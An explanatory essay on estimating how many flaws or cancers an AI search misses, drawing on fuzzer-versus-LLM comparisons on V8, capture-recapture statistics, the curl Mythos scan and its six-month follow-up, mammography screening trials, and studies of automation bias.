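Google runs two very different searchers on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Fuzzilli is a fuzzer, a program that generates huge numbers of inputs, runs them and checks for failures. BigSleep uses a language model to review new code once a day and write a test demonstrating each bug it finds. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026), written for Google's vulnerability research team, Project Zero, compares their results.

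| Reports from April to September 2026 | BigSleep | Fuzzilli |
|---|---|---|
| All bugs | 441 | 316 |
| Classed as vulnerabilities | 95 | 178 |
| Vulnerabilities that led to a fix | 45 | 37 |

The tool with more finds changes twice, depending on what counts as a find. Many of BigSleep's early reports concerned configuration problems with little effect on security, and many of Fuzzilli's reports were duplicates or needed no action. The last row counts only reports that are referred to in at least one code change and that developers did not mark as duplicates or intended behaviour. Groß calls that result roughly a tie.

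Groß puts the overlap between the specific bugs the two tools reported at 25%, but adds that this comparison tends to underestimate it. One reason is that some duplicates go unmatched. On 11 May, Fuzzilli's crash produced a new report because its signature differed slightly from that of a bug already on file. The system closed the report the same day, when the test stopped working, probably because developers had fixed the other bug, and no one had marked it as a duplicate. Another reason is that Fuzzilli usually starts testing new code within a few hours, while BigSleep runs daily and can't report a flaw that developers fix before its next run.

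Project Zero therefore also ran experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 to estimate how much the two tools' findings could in theory overlap, and got roughly 60%. The table below applies both percentages to the six-month counts of 45 and 37. The result depends on what the overlap is a share of, so the table covers three possibilities.

| Overlap as a share of | Total if 25% | Missed by both | Total if 60% | Missed by both |
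|---|---|---|---|---|
| everything either tool found | 102 | 36 | 54 | 3 |
| BigSleep's 45 | 148 | 77 | 62 | 7 |
| Fuzzilli's 37 | 180 | 107 | 75 | 15 |

Going from 25% to 60% cuts the estimated total by about half and the estimated number of flaws both tools missed by a factor of seven or more. The 60% columns show how much the answer depends on a number that Project Zero could measure only roughly. They are not a second estimate for the same six months, because the 60% comes from a different, older set of bugs. Chance also adds uncertainty. If the tools shared 16 finds, BigSleep found 16 of Fuzzilli's 37, and the 95% interval for its recall runs from about 29% to 59%.

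One strength of the comparison is that the tools work so differently. A flaw that is hard to trigger with generated inputs may be easy for a model to find by reading the code, and vice versa. Groß concludes that companies should use both, which follows from either overlap figure.

Both searchers still tend to miss the same kind of bug. They send their reports through a system that sorts crashes, but a program with a logic bug usually keeps running. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Logic bugs are therefore probably under-represented on both lists, and an estimate based on the overlap will leave most of them out.

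### Three or more searchers

With several searchers, an analyst can use the number of cases that only one of them found. If most finds are of this kind, each searcher is reaching only a small part of the total, and there are probably many cases that none of them reached. The statistician Anne Chao turned this into a formula in the 1980s. For t searchers, let f1 be the number of cases that exactly one of them found, and f2 the number that exactly two found. The estimated number that nobody found is

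f0 ≈ ((t − 1) / t) × f1² / (2 × f2)

For two searchers with lists of equal length, Chao's estimator gives the same answer as the two-search formula. If some cases are harder to find than others, it underestimates the number of misses on average, which is why Chao described the result as a lower bound. This holds only if the searchers are equally good, because differences in their ability raise the estimate.

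Echo, a company that sells security-hardened software, ran Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 on three widely used open-source projects, with the same instructions and tools. The company's announcement appears in *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (IT Business Net, 2026). The models initially reported 446 findings. According to *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026), Echo then removed repeated reports, false positives, documented behaviour and problems that an attacker couldn't reach. Of the 121 distinct potential issues that remained, 100 were each reported by only one model, 20 by two and one by all three.

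Chao's formula gives an estimate of 100² / 60, or about 167, issues that no model found, for a total of 288. (The better-known version, meant for a large number of searches, omits the factor (t − 1) / t and gives 250 missed issues and a total of 371.) The counts fit the assumptions closely. If there were 288 issues and each model had an independent one-in-six chance of finding each issue, we would expect exactly one model to find 100 of them, exactly two to find 20, and all three to find 1.3.

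But some of the 121 issues are false alarms, so this fit doesn't show that there are 288 real flaws. The models rated 55 of the issues high or critical, and Echo tried to exploit each of these. Smith (2026), in *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped*, reports that 31 kept their rating, 11 worked but did less damage than the model had predicted, and 13 didn't work at all. At the same rate, about 29 of the 121 issues would be false alarms.

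False alarms tend to be unique to one model because they come from that model misreading the code, whereas a real flaw is there for every model to find. Each false alarm that only one model reports adds to f1, which the formula squares.

| False alarms, all from single models | Real issues found | Estimated misses | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 121 | 167 | 288 |
| 29 | 92 | 84 | 176 |
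| 50 | 71 | 42 | 113 |

Removing 29 false alarms cuts the estimated total by 112, and the remaining counts still fit the assumption that the searchers are independent about as well as before. The estimate is useful only after someone has confirmed the finds, and those reported by only one AI model need confirming most.

Different models can also report the same false alarm. Of the 446 initial findings, all three models reported eight, and Echo's filter removed seven. Any shared false alarms that survive a filter increase the overlap and make the estimate too small.

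Echo's exploit tests are also an imperfect check. GLM-5.3, one of the three models compared, wrote the tests for all the findings, and some of the 13 findings whose tests didn't work may be real flaws that it failed to exploit.

The small overlap has several possible causes. Smith describes a flaw in one project that lets 512 bytes of bad input shut down a service. Mythos found it, GLM-5.3 never opened the file containing it, and GPT-5.6 Sol read the file but was looking for a different kind of attack. Each model ran only once per project, so another run of GLM-5.3 might have opened the file. Without repeat runs, nobody can separate lasting differences between the models from luck in where each one looked. Mythos had the most confirmed findings overall, but GPT-5.6 Sol led on one project. Pooling projects on which different models do best also makes the overlap look too small. Echo sells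 a service that runs several models, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that one is not enough.

*Beyond Fable*, by the security consultancy SRLabs, reports a similar pattern. Four models together found 53 categories of vulnerability in two code bases, but all four had only two of these categories in common. One of the models, Gemma 4, ran on only one of the code bases, so it could not have found categories that appeared only in the other. SRLabs had also not validated the findings behind the categories. For these reasons, putting the counts into Chao's formula would be a mistake.

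### Do language models have the same blind spots?

There are good reasons to doubt that language models are nearly independent searchers, although Echo's results seem to show this. Developers train their models on much of the same public text and code, including reports of past vulnerabilities. These reports cover only flaws that somebody found, so a kind of flaw that people rarely notice will be rare in every model's training data. Some developers also train models on the output of other models. In a comparison such as Echo's, the models use the same instructions, so they may all overlook a kind of attack that the instructions don't mention.

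Most of the direct evidence comes from multiple-choice tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that when two models both get a question wrong, they often give the same answer. More accurate models make more similar mistakes, as do models with shared characteristics, so a team that picks the two best models as searchers may get the least independent pair. Some links are also hard to anticipate. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

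*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked for questions that every model gets wrong. All 37 models in the study got the same 160 problems wrong, out of more than 12,000 in a test called MMLU-Pro. On one of them, all 37 chose the same one of nine wrong answers, and on six more, 36 models chose the same wrong answer. The answer key may be wrong on some of these, since unanimous models are sometimes right. The models are also two years old, and newer ones will have solved many of the 160. But newer models can still share gaps, as with the 23 software flaws in SecPRBench that all eight models missed.

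Models might fail together because they are alike or because some questions are hard. Zinner's self-published *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (2026) tries to separate these explanations. The median agreement between models on 27,842 test items was about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. After Zinner adjusted for the difficulty of each item, the median remaining correlation was about −0.02, so difficulty accounts for most of the joint failures. A later test of ten models found a small remaining link between models from different developers. The groups of models that failed together also didn't match the companies that made them, so choosing models from different companies doesn't guarantee that they fail independently.

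*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) makes a related adjustment when measuring how often two models give the same wrong answer. It uses the other models' answers to estimate how likely each wrong answer is. These adjustments make sense for testing whether two models are unusually alike.

Zinner takes the result as a warning against treating high agreement as a sign of hidden similarity. But for capture-recapture, the cause of the agreement doesn't matter. In the example of easy and hard cases, the two searchers would show no correlation after an adjustment for difficulty, yet the formula still missed 78 of the 200 cases. An analyst could correct for difficulty if they knew how hard each case was, but nobody knows how many hard cases remain undiscovered.

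Multiple-choice tests are an imperfect guide to searching. A model answering a test question sees the whole problem, whereas an agent searching a large program also has to decide where to look. Those decisions vary from run to run, which makes the findings somewhat more independent and may explain why models overlap so little in Echo's study and so much on tests. But looking in different places doesn't help with flaws that every model would misjudge even after opening the right file.

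A good second searcher is one that works differently from the first, such as a fuzzer, a human expert or user reports. A team with three or more searchers can compare the overlap between each pair. If two language models share many more finds with each other than either shares with a fuzzer, an estimate of what they missed based on the two models alone is probably too low. With three lists of finds, an analyst can also estimate how strongly each pair is linked, but only by assuming no further link among all three.

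### Repeating the same search

A team with only one searcher can use it more than once. In the removal method, which Geer also describes, the team takes each round's finds out of the population and watches how fast the catch falls. Suppose every round finds the same fraction p of whatever is left. The first catch is n1 = p × N and the second is n2 = p × (N − n1), so n2 / n1 = 1 − p, and

N ≈ n1² / (n1 − n2)

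In Geer's example, the first catch is 78 frogs and the second is 57. The catch fell by 27%, so each round catches about 27% of the remaining frogs, and there were about 290 at the start.

For software, Geer suggests treating each patch as a removal. If patches keep appearing at a steady rate, the flaws may be too dense for patching to reduce them noticeably. Successive AI scans of one program, such as those of curl, are also a removal process if developers fix what each scan finds.

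Assuming that every scan finds the same fraction of the remaining flaws is a strong assumption. Suppose a program has 100 easy flaws and 900 hard ones, and each scan finds half of the remaining easy flaws and 2% of the remaining hard ones. The first scan finds 68 flaws and the second about 43, so the formula estimates a total of about 185, when there are 1,000. The second scan finds fewer because the easy flaws are running out, but the result looks the same as if the program were nearly clean. Using a better model in the second round has the opposite effect and makes the estimate too high. If that model finds as many flaws as the first did, the formula gives no finite answer. Adding new code between rounds has a similar effect.

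Fuzzers repeat their search millions of times, which allows a more detailed analysis. In *STADS* (2018), the computer scientist Marcel Böhme compares fuzzing to an ecologist's survey of species. Each input is a sample, and a species is anything of interest that an input can trigger, such as a branch of the program or a particular crash. Ecologists had been developing methods for estimating how many species a survey has missed for more than 30 years, and Böhme applied these methods to software.

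The most useful quantity is the discovery probability, the chance that the next input will trigger a new species. A standard estimate is f1 / n, where n is the number of inputs so far and f1 is the number of species that have appeared exactly once. Suppose a fuzzer has run a million inputs, and 20 species have appeared once and 10 twice. The discovery probability is then about 20 in a million, or one in 50,000. Chao's formula estimates the number of undiscovered species as 20² / (2 × 10) = 20. If they are all equally rare, another million inputs would reduce the discovery probability to about one in 136,000.

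This gives a meaningful result even if the fuzzer has found no vulnerabilities. If every vulnerability would count as a new species, the chance that the next input exposes a vulnerability can't be higher than the chance that it exposes a new species. Böhme calls this residual risk. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) uses the same reasoning to predict how the risk will fall if the fuzzer keeps running, so a company can decide when more testing is no longer worth the cost.

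The estimates cover only what that fuzzer could eventually find. *STADS* describes the remaining risk as the risk of a detectable vulnerability, which excludes logic bugs that never cause a visible failure. The calculation also works best if the fuzzer generates its inputs the same way throughout. Many fuzzers instead build new inputs from those that reached new code, so early results may be a poor guide to later ones.

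The same calculation can help a team decide whether to run an AI agent again. If 20 runs on the same code have found 60 confirmed flaws, and 12 of these turned up in only one run, the next run should find about 12 / 20, or 0.6, new flaws. When that number gets close to zero, the agent has found nearly everything it is likely to find, but it may still have missed most of the flaws. In a test reported in The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced a known flaw in the operating system OpenBSD in all three of its runs, while GPT-5.4 missed it every time. A team that ran only GPT-5.4 would have got consistent results, and no estimate based on them would have included the flaw.

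## What turns up later: follow-up of deployed systems

A flaw that an AI misses on every run may still come to light later, because someone else reports it or an attacker uses it. Follow-up takes advantage of this. The team keeps the list of leads, waits, and counts the true cases that surface by another route. It leaves out cases that arose after the search, since the AI could not have found them. If the search found F true cases and S misses have surfaced since, then

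recall ≤ F / (F + S)

In the running example, F is 800. If 200 misses surface over the next two years, recall is at most 80%. It is probably lower, because some misses take longer to surface and others never do. If the S misses that surface in that time are a share q of all misses, the search missed S / q cases, though nobody can observe q directly. If q is one half, 200 surfaced misses imply 400 in all and a recall of 67%.

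The method needs good records: an exact copy of what the AI searched, the full list of leads, and some way to tell when each later case began to exist. It doesn't need a random sample or planted cases.

### curl and the Mythos scan

curl, a program and software library for transferring data over the internet, has all three. It runs in an estimated 30 billion installations. Its team publishes an advisory for every vulnerability it confirms and works out the first and last version that contain it. One of its scans is also public in full.

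In April, before that scan, Stenberg (2026), curl's founder and lead developer, wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that security reports to the project were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, that almost all involved AI, and that 15% to 16% described real vulnerabilities. He thought curl might publish close to 50 vulnerabilities during the year.

On 6 May, someone with access to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model then open only to selected organisations, ran it on curl's 178,000 lines of code. The resulting report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". After spending several hours on them, curl's security team agreed that one was a vulnerability (Stenberg, 2026). Of the other four, three described behaviour that curl's documentation already mentions, and the team judged one to be an ordinary bug.

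The real flaw was minor. Some connections, such as those to mail servers, start unencrypted and then switch to encryption. curl could reuse one of these for a later transfer that had stricter security settings. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing", though he added that AI tools in general find far more than older code analysers did.

In May, the short list of five leads and one confirmation was equally consistent with curl having few flaws left and with the scan having missed most of them. The report favoured the first explanation, describing curl as one of the most heavily tested programs of its kind.

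### Counting the flaws that were already there

curl had published 188 vulnerabilities by the time of the scan. Over the next six months it published 51 more: 18 with its June release, which Stenberg (2026) called a project record, nine in September (Stenberg 2026, *25 years on Apple computers*), and 24 in October. According to curl's vulnerability table for mid-November, 46 of the 51 affect version 8.20.0, which came out a week before the scan. The other five were introduced in later code.

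Only one of the 46 flaws that curl had confirmed by mid-November came from the scan, so the scan's recall on those flaws was about 2%.

This count is slightly uncertain. Developers changed the code during the week between the release and the scan, and may have added or removed a few flaws. Some of the 45 misses might also match the four findings that the team rejected in May. But even if all four matched, recall would be only 5 out of 46, or 11%.

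The yearly total can't replace this count. In November, Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* and other posts from that autumn put the number of vulnerabilities confirmed so far in 2026 at 81. That number includes flaws that developers had fixed before the scan and others they introduced after it, so we can't compute recall from it without knowing which versions each flaw affected.

Other people found many of the misses almost at once. CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2026/VULN678* (2026), a French security bulletin that reprints curl's June advisories, lists ten more flaws reported between 8 and 22 May, all in version 8.20.0. A researcher at the security company AISLE reported four, and others came from teams at Microsoft and Tencent and from independent researchers.

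#### Areas that the scan marked as clean

Unlike most searches, this one left a record of what the AI had passed over and why. Its plan called for writing down negative results so that a restarted scan would not repeat the work. Stenberg posted the log, *curl security review log* (bagder, 2026), under his GitHub name. It marks dozens of areas as "clean", but researchers later found flaws in several of them.

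| Area marked as clean | Flaw found there later | Date of report |
|---|---|---|
| Handling of unusual host names, including in cookies | A trailing dot in a name lets a site set cookies for unrelated sites | 13 May |
| Login code used by mail protocols | curl can free the same memory twice | 14 May |
| Reading of stored passwords | curl can use a different user's password | 14 May |
| HTTP/2, a protocol for web traffic | curl can use memory it has already freed | 5 August |

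The log lists trailing dots among the things to look for, so the AI was searching for flaws of this kind when it missed the cookie flaw. The log also includes the statement "Zero memory-safety vulnerabilities found", but at least four of the 46 flaws are memory errors, including the two in the table. curl's *CVE-2026-18924* (2026), the advisory for the HTTP/2 flaw, traces the flaw to version 7.44.0, long before the scan.

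In another case, the AI compared two lists of encryption settings to see whether curl fails to check any of them before it reuses a connection. In its summary, the AI named one gap and treated every other setting as covered. A week later, AISLE's researcher reported that curl failed to check settings for the user's private key. That flaw had been in curl since version 7.7 in 2001.

In these misses, the AI examined the relevant code and judged it safe, whereas in Echo's comparison GLM-5.3 never opened the file containing the flaw. Sending the AI back to the same places with the same instructions therefore might not have helped. The log also shows that a "clean" mark is weak evidence that code is safe until someone has tested the mark.

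One later flaw is harder to classify. The log includes a crash in curl's command-line tool when someone gives it a form with a huge number of fields, which was set aside because curl trusts what its user types. In October, the curl project published a vulnerability with a similar cause in the library function that frees such forms. The AI had noticed the pattern in the tool but did not report it in the library function, where the project counts it as a vulnerability.

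### What else changed by November

curl joined Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that scans important open-source projects, at the end of October. On 5 November, it received a report of 45 vulnerabilities. The team confirmed five, all of low severity. It judged 36 to be ordinary bugs and three not to be bugs at all. The last one had the problem backwards, and its proposed repair would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

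The two scans differed in too many ways to support the conclusion that Anthropic's tools found five times as many flaws in November while precision fell from 20% to 11%.

Anthropic may have used a different model, since it doesn't seem to disclose which one runs the service. The instructions were probably different too. The May plan focused on obscure protocols, recent changes and error handling, on the assumption that the most heavily used code was unlikely to contain flaws. Every finding had to pass five checks, and uncertain ones went on a separate list. Such a plan reduces false alarms but can also discard real flaws.

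The code had also changed. Before May, curl's developers had used AI tools from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI, and the results led to 200 to 300 fixes in eight to ten months, probably a dozen or more of them for vulnerabilities. Mythos therefore searched the program after many of the easy flaws had been fixed. The 2% fairly describes how it did on what was left, but it would probably have found a larger share of the flaws in a program that no AI had scanned.

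Finally, the curl team changed what counts as a true case. Overwhelmed by reports, it gradually raised its requirements for a low-severity vulnerability and began treating more far-fetched problems as ordinary bugs. Some of the 36 bugs from November might have counted as vulnerabilities in May. Some of the 45 misses from the May scan might not count under the November rule, which would make the scan's recall look better. A version history can show when a flaw entered the code, but to correct for the change of definition, the team would have to judge old and new reports again by one standard.

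A simple count also gives every flaw equal weight. In September, an Anthropic researcher using OSS Scanner reported a flaw that could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. Stenberg called it one of curl's worst in a long time. Finding one such flaw may be worth more than finding ten of the kind the team now dismisses.

### Why curl's misses came to light

Flaws can stay hidden through decades of ordinary use until someone looks for them. After the June release, curl's list for version 8.20.0 had 18 flaws, three of which had been in the program for more than twenty years. Stenberg notes that AI tools tend to report problems that no user has ever run into.

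Many people were looking at curl. AISLE improved its product in late summer, then audited curl and found 18 of the 24 vulnerabilities published in October. Only five of the flaws published after the scan were introduced after version 8.20.0, so at least 13 of AISLE's 18 were already in the code in May. If AISLE hadn't done that audit and nobody else had found those flaws, the list of 46 would have had at most 33 entries.

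The scan itself drew some of this attention. AISLE (2026) reports that Stenberg's post about the single confirmed flaw "unleashed a wave of research". Fewer people would have searched a little-known program with exactly the same flaws. Six months after the same scan, that program might have had one confirmed flaw and no others known, which would put the scan's apparent recall at 100%.

The estimate also keeps changing as the search continues. After the June release, the scan had found one of 18 known flaws, or 6%. By mid-November, the count was one of 46. At that time, the table listed no flaws for the newest version, 8.23.0, which had been out for about a month. curl publishes its advisories with the release that fixes the flaws, so a new version always starts with none listed.

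The later searchers also resemble the first one in using AI. Stenberg says that all of the hundreds of reports curl had received in recent months involved AI, and that he had not seen an AI report a new kind of vulnerability. Follow-up has therefore revealed flaws that one AI missed but another could find. If all current models overlook some kinds of flaw, those flaws are mostly still missing from the 46.

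### Cancers between screenings

Unlike a software flaw, a tumour may grow until a woman feels a lump and sees a doctor, whether or not anyone is still examining her mammogram. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a negative screening and before the next is due. Verification bias arises because few women with a negative mammogram have a biopsy, and interval cancers supply some of the missing diagnoses.

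Interval cancers are an imperfect count of misses. Some tumours grow so fast that they were invisible or didn't exist at the screening. Radiologists can look at the old image again, but they now know there is a cancer, so they may see signs that no one could fairly have been expected to notice. Some missed tumours grow so slowly that they cause no symptoms before the next screening, so they don't count as interval cancers.

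The best evidence of this kind on AI comes from a Swedish trial that Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Radiologists in this group could see the software's output, which may have influenced where they looked.

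| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The interval cancers count as the misses here, so the AI group's sensitivity is 338 out of 420. The AI group also had no more false alarms, and interim results had shown a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading work.

The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers (cancers that surface between screenings), but the difference was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial's main purpose was to check that using AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and the result narrowly rules out an increase that large. It doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

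About two-thirds of the gain in sensitivity comes from finding cancers that, in the other group, did not surface before the next screening. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. If it had had 93 interval cancers, as the other group did, its sensitivity would still have been 338 out of 431, or 78.4%.

Some of those extra cancers would have become dangerous later, and finding them early is valuable. Others might never have caused harm, a problem known as overdiagnosis. Longer follow-up can help separate the two. If AI mainly finds dangerous cancers earlier, women in the AI group should have fewer cancers at later screenings. If it mainly finds harmless ones, no such drop will offset the extra cases.

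### What randomisation adds

The Swedish trial can't observe q, the share of misses that surface, any more than curl can. But it can compare two ways of searching without knowing q. Suppose one group has M1 misses, the other has M2, and the same share surfaces in both. Then

(q × M1) / (q × M2) = M1 / M2

and the unknown q cancels. Random assignment makes this assumption reasonable at the start, because the two groups are alike apart from chance. Women in both groups also notice symptoms and see doctors in much the same way. Cancers that begin after the screening are about equally common in both groups, so they make the ratio harder to read but do not favour either method.

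The assumption can still fail if one method is especially good at finding one kind of cancer. If AI finds more of the slow-growing cancers, the ones it misses will grow faster on average, and a larger share of them will surface before the next screening. The ratio of interval cancers will then make AI look worse at reducing misses than it is. This is a reason to report the cancers found at screening alongside those found later, as Gommers and colleagues did.

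curl has no comparison group. Nobody kept a second copy of its code, with the same users and the same researchers looking at it, for a different AI to scan in May. The nearest substitute would be to run several systems on one frozen version, keep their reports away from the developers, and score all of them against the flaws that surface later. Every system would then face the same code and the same definition of a vulnerability. But sealing the reports would mean leaving known flaws in a program that billions of devices use, so this could only work with old versions or for a short time.

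### Whose misses does follow-up count?

A radiologist read every mammogram in the Swedish trial, including those the software scored low. The 82 interval cancers are therefore misses by the software and the radiologists together. They do not show how many cancers would be missed if radiologists read only the images the software picked out.

To count the software's own misses, someone has to compare its verdict on each image with that of a person who read the same image. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer screening in mammography (AI-STREAM)* (Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports a South Korean study of 24,543 women that allows this comparison. Breast radiologists read each mammogram first without the software's output and then with it, and found 123 cancers unaided and 140 with the software's help.

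The 17 additional cancers are ones that the radiologists missed and the software helped them find. The software missed other cancers. On its own, it picked out about 5.2 cancers per thousand women, compared with 5.7 for radiologists who used it, so it missed roughly a dozen of the 140. The radiologists found those because they were reading every image.

This puts the software's recall at about nine in ten, but only for cancers found at screening. A cancer that both the software and the radiologist missed is in neither count, and these preliminary results do not yet include interval cancers. As with the overlap between two searchers, the missing cases are probably the hardest to find, so the true recall is likely lower.

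### Slow answers

The Swedish trial screened its last women in December 2022 and published its interval cancer results in January 2026. Screening programmes can tolerate this delay because they may use one version of their software for years. Software companies replace their AI models every few months, so a three-year-old result would describe a system that no longer exists. Even the six-month follow-up of the May scan of curl ended after Anthropic had released a newer model than Mythos.

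The delay is worse because misses are rare. The Swedish trial recorded 175 interval cancers among about 106,000 women. If AI reduces interval cancers by 12%, a trial would need to record about 1,900 of them to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. That would require more than a million women, or eleven trials of the same size.

Follow-up is also weakest where people trust the AI most. The dozen cancers in AI-STREAM were found promptly because radiologists still read the images that the software had not flagged. If a clinic stops reading those images to save time, the same cancers will be found only when they cause symptoms. Until then, the clinic's records will show fewer misses, even though its patients are worse off.

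Missed flaws in software don't produce symptoms that can be relied on to reveal them later. Stenberg's team is already considering whether to leave Anthropic's scanning programme if the findings remain trivial, because each report takes time that its few maintainers don't have. If a project stops accepting outside reports or researchers move on to other programs, the list of known misses stops growing, even if flaws remain in the code.

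## How AI leads change where people look

Most ways of counting misses rely on people finding some of the cases the AI missed. In the South Korean mammography study, radiologists found about a dozen cancers the software had missed, but they had read every image before they saw its output. People who see the leads first may search differently. They may stop sooner, look mainly at the areas the software marks, or dismiss something suspicious because the software did not mark it. Psychologists call this over-reliance on a machine "automation bias". It can lead to omission errors, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no warning.

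### Cancers that the software left unmarked

In a British trial, 50 readers judged 180 sets of mammograms with and without R2 ImageChecker, a program that marks suspicious areas. On average, the marks did not significantly change how many cancers the readers recognised or how many healthy women they sent for more tests. In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied what readers do when such a program misses a cancer, which had happened only about 16 times in the trial.

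Twenty of the trial's readers judged a new set of 60 cases, 30 of them cancers, with the software's output. The software had marked 10 of the cancers correctly. It had marked only harmless areas on 11 others and nothing on the remaining nine. Nineteen different readers later judged the same cases without the software's output.

| Correct decisions | With the software's output | Without it |
|---|---|---|
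| Cancers marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers left unmarked | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy cases with marks | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy cases without marks | 94% | 88% |

Readers with the software recognised fewer than half as many of the unmarked cancers as readers without it. Some of these cancers were probably invisible on the images. After Alberdi and colleagues removed six such cases, readers recognised 33% of the rest with the software and 54% without it.

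Alberdi and colleagues did not assign readers to the two groups at random, but recruited the second group, which worked without the software, only because the first had done so badly with it. The first group also did nine points worse on correctly marked cancers, which the marks can hardly explain. That gap may be chance, but if it reflects a difference between the groups, a similar difference could account for nine points of the 25-point gap on unmarked cancers. However, 12 of the 20 readers with the software were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without it, so the group that did worse did not lack qualified readers.

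Relying on the software was also reasonable, given what these readers had seen before. Each set of 60 cases in the earlier trial had included between 7 and 13 cases without marks, and only one or two of those were cancers. The program put marks on most healthy cases too, so a missing mark was more informative than a mark. But in the new set, a third of the unmarked cases were cancers, and few readers seem to have noticed the change. Of the ten readers who filled in a questionnaire afterwards, four thought the software had missed the same share of cancers as before, and five thought its marks were more useful than in the trial because fewer were distracting.

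Such a loss is easy to miss in a trial that reports only averages. Suppose a program marks 90% of cancers, and its users become 25 percentage points less likely to recognise the other 10%. A gain of only 2.8 points on the marked cancers would offset that loss. AuntMinnieEurope, a radiology news site, reports that although the average in the British trial was flat, a further analysis found gains and losses that depended on the reader's skill and the difficulty of the case. The Swedish trial, in which radiologists with AI found more cancers, is also compatible with a loss on cancers that the software scored low.

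### Prompts and rare targets in the laboratory

Half of the cases in Alberdi and colleagues' set were cancers, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in British screening. This difference matters because people miss more targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers looked for tools in pictures of overlapping objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and up to 30% when one in a hundred did. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe found the same effect in radiologists in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013). They slipped 50 cancers into a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed far more of them there than when they later judged the same images in a session where half of the cases were cancers.

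An AI that sorts material into leads and an excluded pool changes how common true cases are in what people look at. In the running example, 80% of the leads are true cases, but as few as one in 5,000 items in the excluded pool are. People miss the largest share of true cases when those cases are rare, as they are in the excluded pool. This is another reason for auditors to mix some leads into a random sample of that pool.

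Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017), in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, tested how computer prompts affect the search for rare targets. Radiologists have too little time for experiments in which almost every image shows healthy tissue, so the researchers trained volunteers to look for masses in real mammogram images. The volunteers missed fewer cancers when the prompt was in the right place. When it was in the wrong place, they missed more cancers than without any prompts, and in the experiments with several kinds of mass they raised more false alarms. They were also more likely to misidentify a mass outside the prompted area.

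*Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (2023) describes two ways that prompts can cause a miss. During the search, a prompt draws attention to one area, so people look less at the rest. A prompt can also affect how people judge a mass after they find it. In one experiment, a misplaced prompt made them more likely to judge a cancer benign. This second effect has appeared in only some of this laboratory's experiments. If the effect is real, making people look everywhere won't be enough, because some of them will see the cancer and dismiss it.

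People can over-rely on software even when it doesn't mark suspicious spots on an image. In *The message matters* (2024), the software gave only a written verdict on the whole image. Volunteers missed more cancers when it advised against recalling the patient, or when it gave no message in a test where only suspicious images got one. The effect was stronger when every image got a verdict. A tool that labels everything it passes over as "clean", like the log of the curl scan, may therefore discourage a second look more than one that lists only its leads.

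Recent experiments with face recognition partly confirm these results. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, asked people whether two photographs showed the same person and showed them the answers of a system that was right about every pair. No participant matched its accuracy, so each must have overruled it on some pairs. Those who saw only its yes-or-no answer tended to answer "match" and were overconfident about difficult pairs.

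Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, gave 149 members of the public a photograph of a robber and three candidates with made-up confidence scores. People rated whichever face had a score of 98 as more similar to the robber (4.2 out of 7 on average) than the one with a score of 84 (3.2). But the scores did not change whom people chose, as each score attracted about a third of the choices. In all, 110 people picked someone, although all three candidates were presumably innocent lookalikes.

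### How a ranked list causes two kinds of error

Fingerprint examiners have worked with computer-made lists of leads for decades. An automated fingerprint identification system compares a print from a crime scene with a database and returns the closest matches in ranked order. Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, altered these lists before 23 examiners saw them in their normal casework. Some lists left out the true match, and the others had it in one of four positions, two in the upper part of the list and two in the lower part. The examiners went through 3,680 lists of 15 prints each.

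How often the examiners missed a true match, either by wrongly ruling it out or by calling the comparison inconclusive, depended on its position in the list. When they wrongly declared a match, they were more likely to pick a print near the top, even if the right print was further down the same list. Stewart and Kukucka add that the examiners spent more time on whichever print came first. According to Dror and Wertheim, position mattered most when examiners compared the prints quickly, and the similarity scores on the list had no effect.

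Both errors can come from the sensible habit of taking a print's place on the list into account. Suppose half of all lists contain the true match, and when they do, the software puts it first nine times out of ten. Before comparing anything, an examiner can give the first print a 45% chance of being the match, and each of the other 14 about 0.4%. Suppose a print then shows a resemblance that is 20 times as likely if it came from the same finger. That resemblance raises the chance of a match to 94% for the first print, but to only 7% for any other. If a lookalike is first and the true match is tenth, an examiner who reasons this way will falsely match the lookalike and miss the true match, even though the resemblances are equally good.

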